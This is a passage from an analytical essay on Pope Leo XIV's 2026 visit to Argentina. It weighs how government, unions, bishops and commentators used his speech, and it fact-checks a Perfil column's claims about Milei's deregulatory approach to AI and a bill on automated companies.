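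The silence is easy to understand. AI took up only a short part of the UCA speech, while social justice has divided Milei from the Church for years, a dispute Argentine journalists know well. Quarrelling with a popular visitor would also have been unwise a year before a presidential election, and the government had little to gain from a debate in which it would have to explain who compensates the victims of an automated company. None of this proves that officials avoided the subject deliberately, since journalists may not have asked about it.

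There is no sign that the visit changed policy. The company bill was still in committee when the ordinary sessions of Congress ended on 30 November, and the government announced no new safeguards for it. The severance funds created by the labour reform opened on 1 December, as planned. The government issued a decree because of the visit, and Minuto Uno consulted it to tell readers whether they had a public holiday.

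Three weeks is a short time for legislation to change, and Congress had other business, including the government's attempt in mid-November to suspend the primary elections due before the 2027 vote. Perfil also describes tension between Karina Milei and Patricia Bullrich, the party's Senate leader, over control of its senators. That dispute could affect the company bill's progress at least as much as Leo's remarks.

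### Unions, employers, bishops and the opposition

Much less is on record about how other groups used the speech. Obarrio reported that officials expected the opposition to use it, and Ravier's complaint about the "Peronist Pope" indicates that the argument had reached the media by the end of the visit. The government's critics in turn accused it of trying to claim Leo as its own. El Ágora Digital's *El Papa reivindicó la justicia social y complicó la maniobra de LLA* (2026) argued that the UCA speech had spoiled an attempt by Milei's party, La Libertad Avanza, to appropriate his message.

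Leo called unions indispensable, which may help the CGT in its public campaign against the labour reform but gives judges no legal reason to strike the reform down. His praise was conditional, so if a union leader quotes only the first half of the sentence, opponents can respond with the rest. Employers can quote Leo's description of business as a noble task, but their critics can likewise cite his warning about profit.

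The speech was probably more useful to the social movements. Política Argentina's *León XIV reivindicó la justicia social, defendió a los sindicatos* (2026) quotes Leo as describing *cartoneros*, small farmers and artisans as living expressions of an "active subsidiarity" that Francis had defended. Milei's government has accused the leaders of many of the organisations that represent them of managing poverty for their own benefit, and in 2024 it ended these organisations' role as intermediaries in welfare programmes. El Destape lists the discrediting of social movements among the policies to which Leo had objected.

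Leo also met Argentina's bishops on 9 November and urged them to stand by the most vulnerable. The bishops had already criticised public life under Milei. At the national holiday service in May 2025, which Milei attended, the archbishop of Buenos Aires, Jorge García Cuerva, condemned constant insults and the aggression of social media. An AI law is a more technical subject, and bishops who want to argue for one will find more help in the encyclical than in what Leo told them about poverty.

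### Commentators on the economic message

Most of the criticism of Milei was based on Leo's principle that the economy should serve people. Política Argentina contrasted this principle with Milei's programme of deregulation, lower public spending and a leading role for the market, but acknowledged that Leo had not mentioned the president or his administration. Diario Junio also said that the teaching behind the speech conflicted with much of the government's economic policy.

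Milei also thinks his economy serves people, because he expects free markets to make them richer. He and Leo differ more clearly on employment policy, where Leo's speech gives the state a role that Milei rejects.

Sieira (2026) made a similar case in *El papa León XIV tocó cinco puntos sensibles para Milei*, reading the speech of 8 November as a call for dialogue that touched on five sensitive points for Milei. Minuto Uno added education, universities, research, disability and the need for politicians to choose their words carefully to the list. These are awkward subjects for Milei, who has fought Congress over university and disability funding and regularly insults opponents. The list is more persuasive than a general claim about capitalism because readers can compare each item with a particular decision.

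Some commentators made claims that the speeches don't support. El Destape called the government "desperate", but the evidence in its article is a diplomatic post by Quirno and the repeated word "pastoral". An opinion column in Diario Junio, *León XIV: el látigo invisible*, said nobody had ever challenged Milei so directly in front of so many people. The audience was large, but "directly" is doubtful because Leo never named Milei at UCA. The column also attributes Leo's attitude to the history of the Jesuits, who organised indigenous settlements in colonial South America. Leo, unlike Francis, is an Augustinian and not a Jesuit, so that explanation fails, though the column may still be right about the speech's effect.

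Both sides tended to ask whether Leo had criticised Milei, which depends on Leo's intentions. It is easier to compare what he asked for with what the government is doing. By that comparison, the critics are right about full employment policy and social justice, and the government is right that Leo didn't prescribe a particular budget, labour law or company law.

### Commentators on AI

Writing in Infobae on 2 November, before the tour began, Lejtman contrasted Leo's request for adequate legal instruments with Milei's promise to leave AI free. He treated their positions as the local version of a dispute across the West about whether to regulate AI preventively. He also compared the people they cite. Leo's encyclical draws on Nelson Mandela, Hannah Arendt, Plato and J.R.R. Tolkien as well as earlier popes, while Milei's speeches mention Donald Trump, Adam Smith, Thomas Edison and Joseph Schumpeter,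 and use Terminator and Astro Boy as examples.

Lejtman describes the contrast more carefully, saying that Milei opposes *preventive* regulation. This leaves room for rules after the fact, which Milei grudgingly accepted in the speech Lejtman quotes. Lejtman also predicted that Leo would set out his position on AI during the tour, but Leo did so only briefly in Argentina, and the encyclical remains the main source for it.

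Martínez, who teaches computing at the Universidad del Salvador in Buenos Aires and works in software security for the city government, made his argument after the visit. He begins with what he calls a paradox: the first American pope, whom he considers the most technological of modern times, came to talk about algorithms, work and dignity rather than miracles. He then uses Leo's story of Nehemiah to ask what Argentina is building and for whom, which leads to his contrast between two philosophies of regulation.

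Martínez is right that a rule can help a technology develop. If a bank must record why its lending model rejected somebody, it has a reason to choose a model whose decisions it can explain. But the rule also costs the bank money and may keep out a smaller competitor. Rules often guide development and hinder it at the same time, so a legislator has to compare the two effects. Martínez presents a choice between two philosophies, which makes the government's position look less reasonable than it is and gives its opponents no way to judge which rules are good.

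### The Perfil column's claims

Martínez writes in Perfil that the government is betting on "total deregulation" as a competitive advantage. That phrase is close to what Milei promises foreign investors, but it misdescribes Argentine law. Data protection, consumer and civil liability rules already apply to AI, even if the state enforces some of them weakly, and the company bill would add others, including a duty to appoint a human administrator. "Betting on" is fair because it describes a strategy without implying that Congress has approved it.

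His claim that there are no prior controls is mostly accurate for AI models. No general statute requires developers to test or license a model before release, and Milei has promised to keep it that way. But no such statute existed when he took office, so its absence is not a result of his deregulation. Some industries, such as medical devices, still require prior approval.

The phrase "limited liability for companies" mixes existing law with a proposal. Argentine companies can already offer limited liability to their owners, including owners who use AI to run the business. The bill, which is not law, would confirm the same protection for automated companies. The phrase is also slightly misleading because limited liability protects a company's investors, not the company itself.

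The tax benefits are the least certain of the four. Martínez mentions them as an advantage for anyone who operates with AI agents in the country, and at the United Nations Milei offered tax benefits to AI companies, but the company bill contains none. RIGI already offers tax benefits to large technology projects, whether or not they use AI agents. A small firm would get no special tax rate for replacing its staff with agents.

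The column describes the Pope's position more accurately, with some small mistakes. Leo does ask for legal rules, independent oversight and a wider distribution of technological power, but in the encyclical, not in the passage on AI at UCA. Martínez reports him saying at UCA that algorithms cannot replace human "judgement", while other newspapers quote "discernment", which has a stronger moral meaning. Martínez also writes that Leo warned that unregulated automation destroys jobs. Leo said that it *can* put them at risk, which is a more cautious claim and a better one, because little is known so far about AI's effect on Argentine employment.
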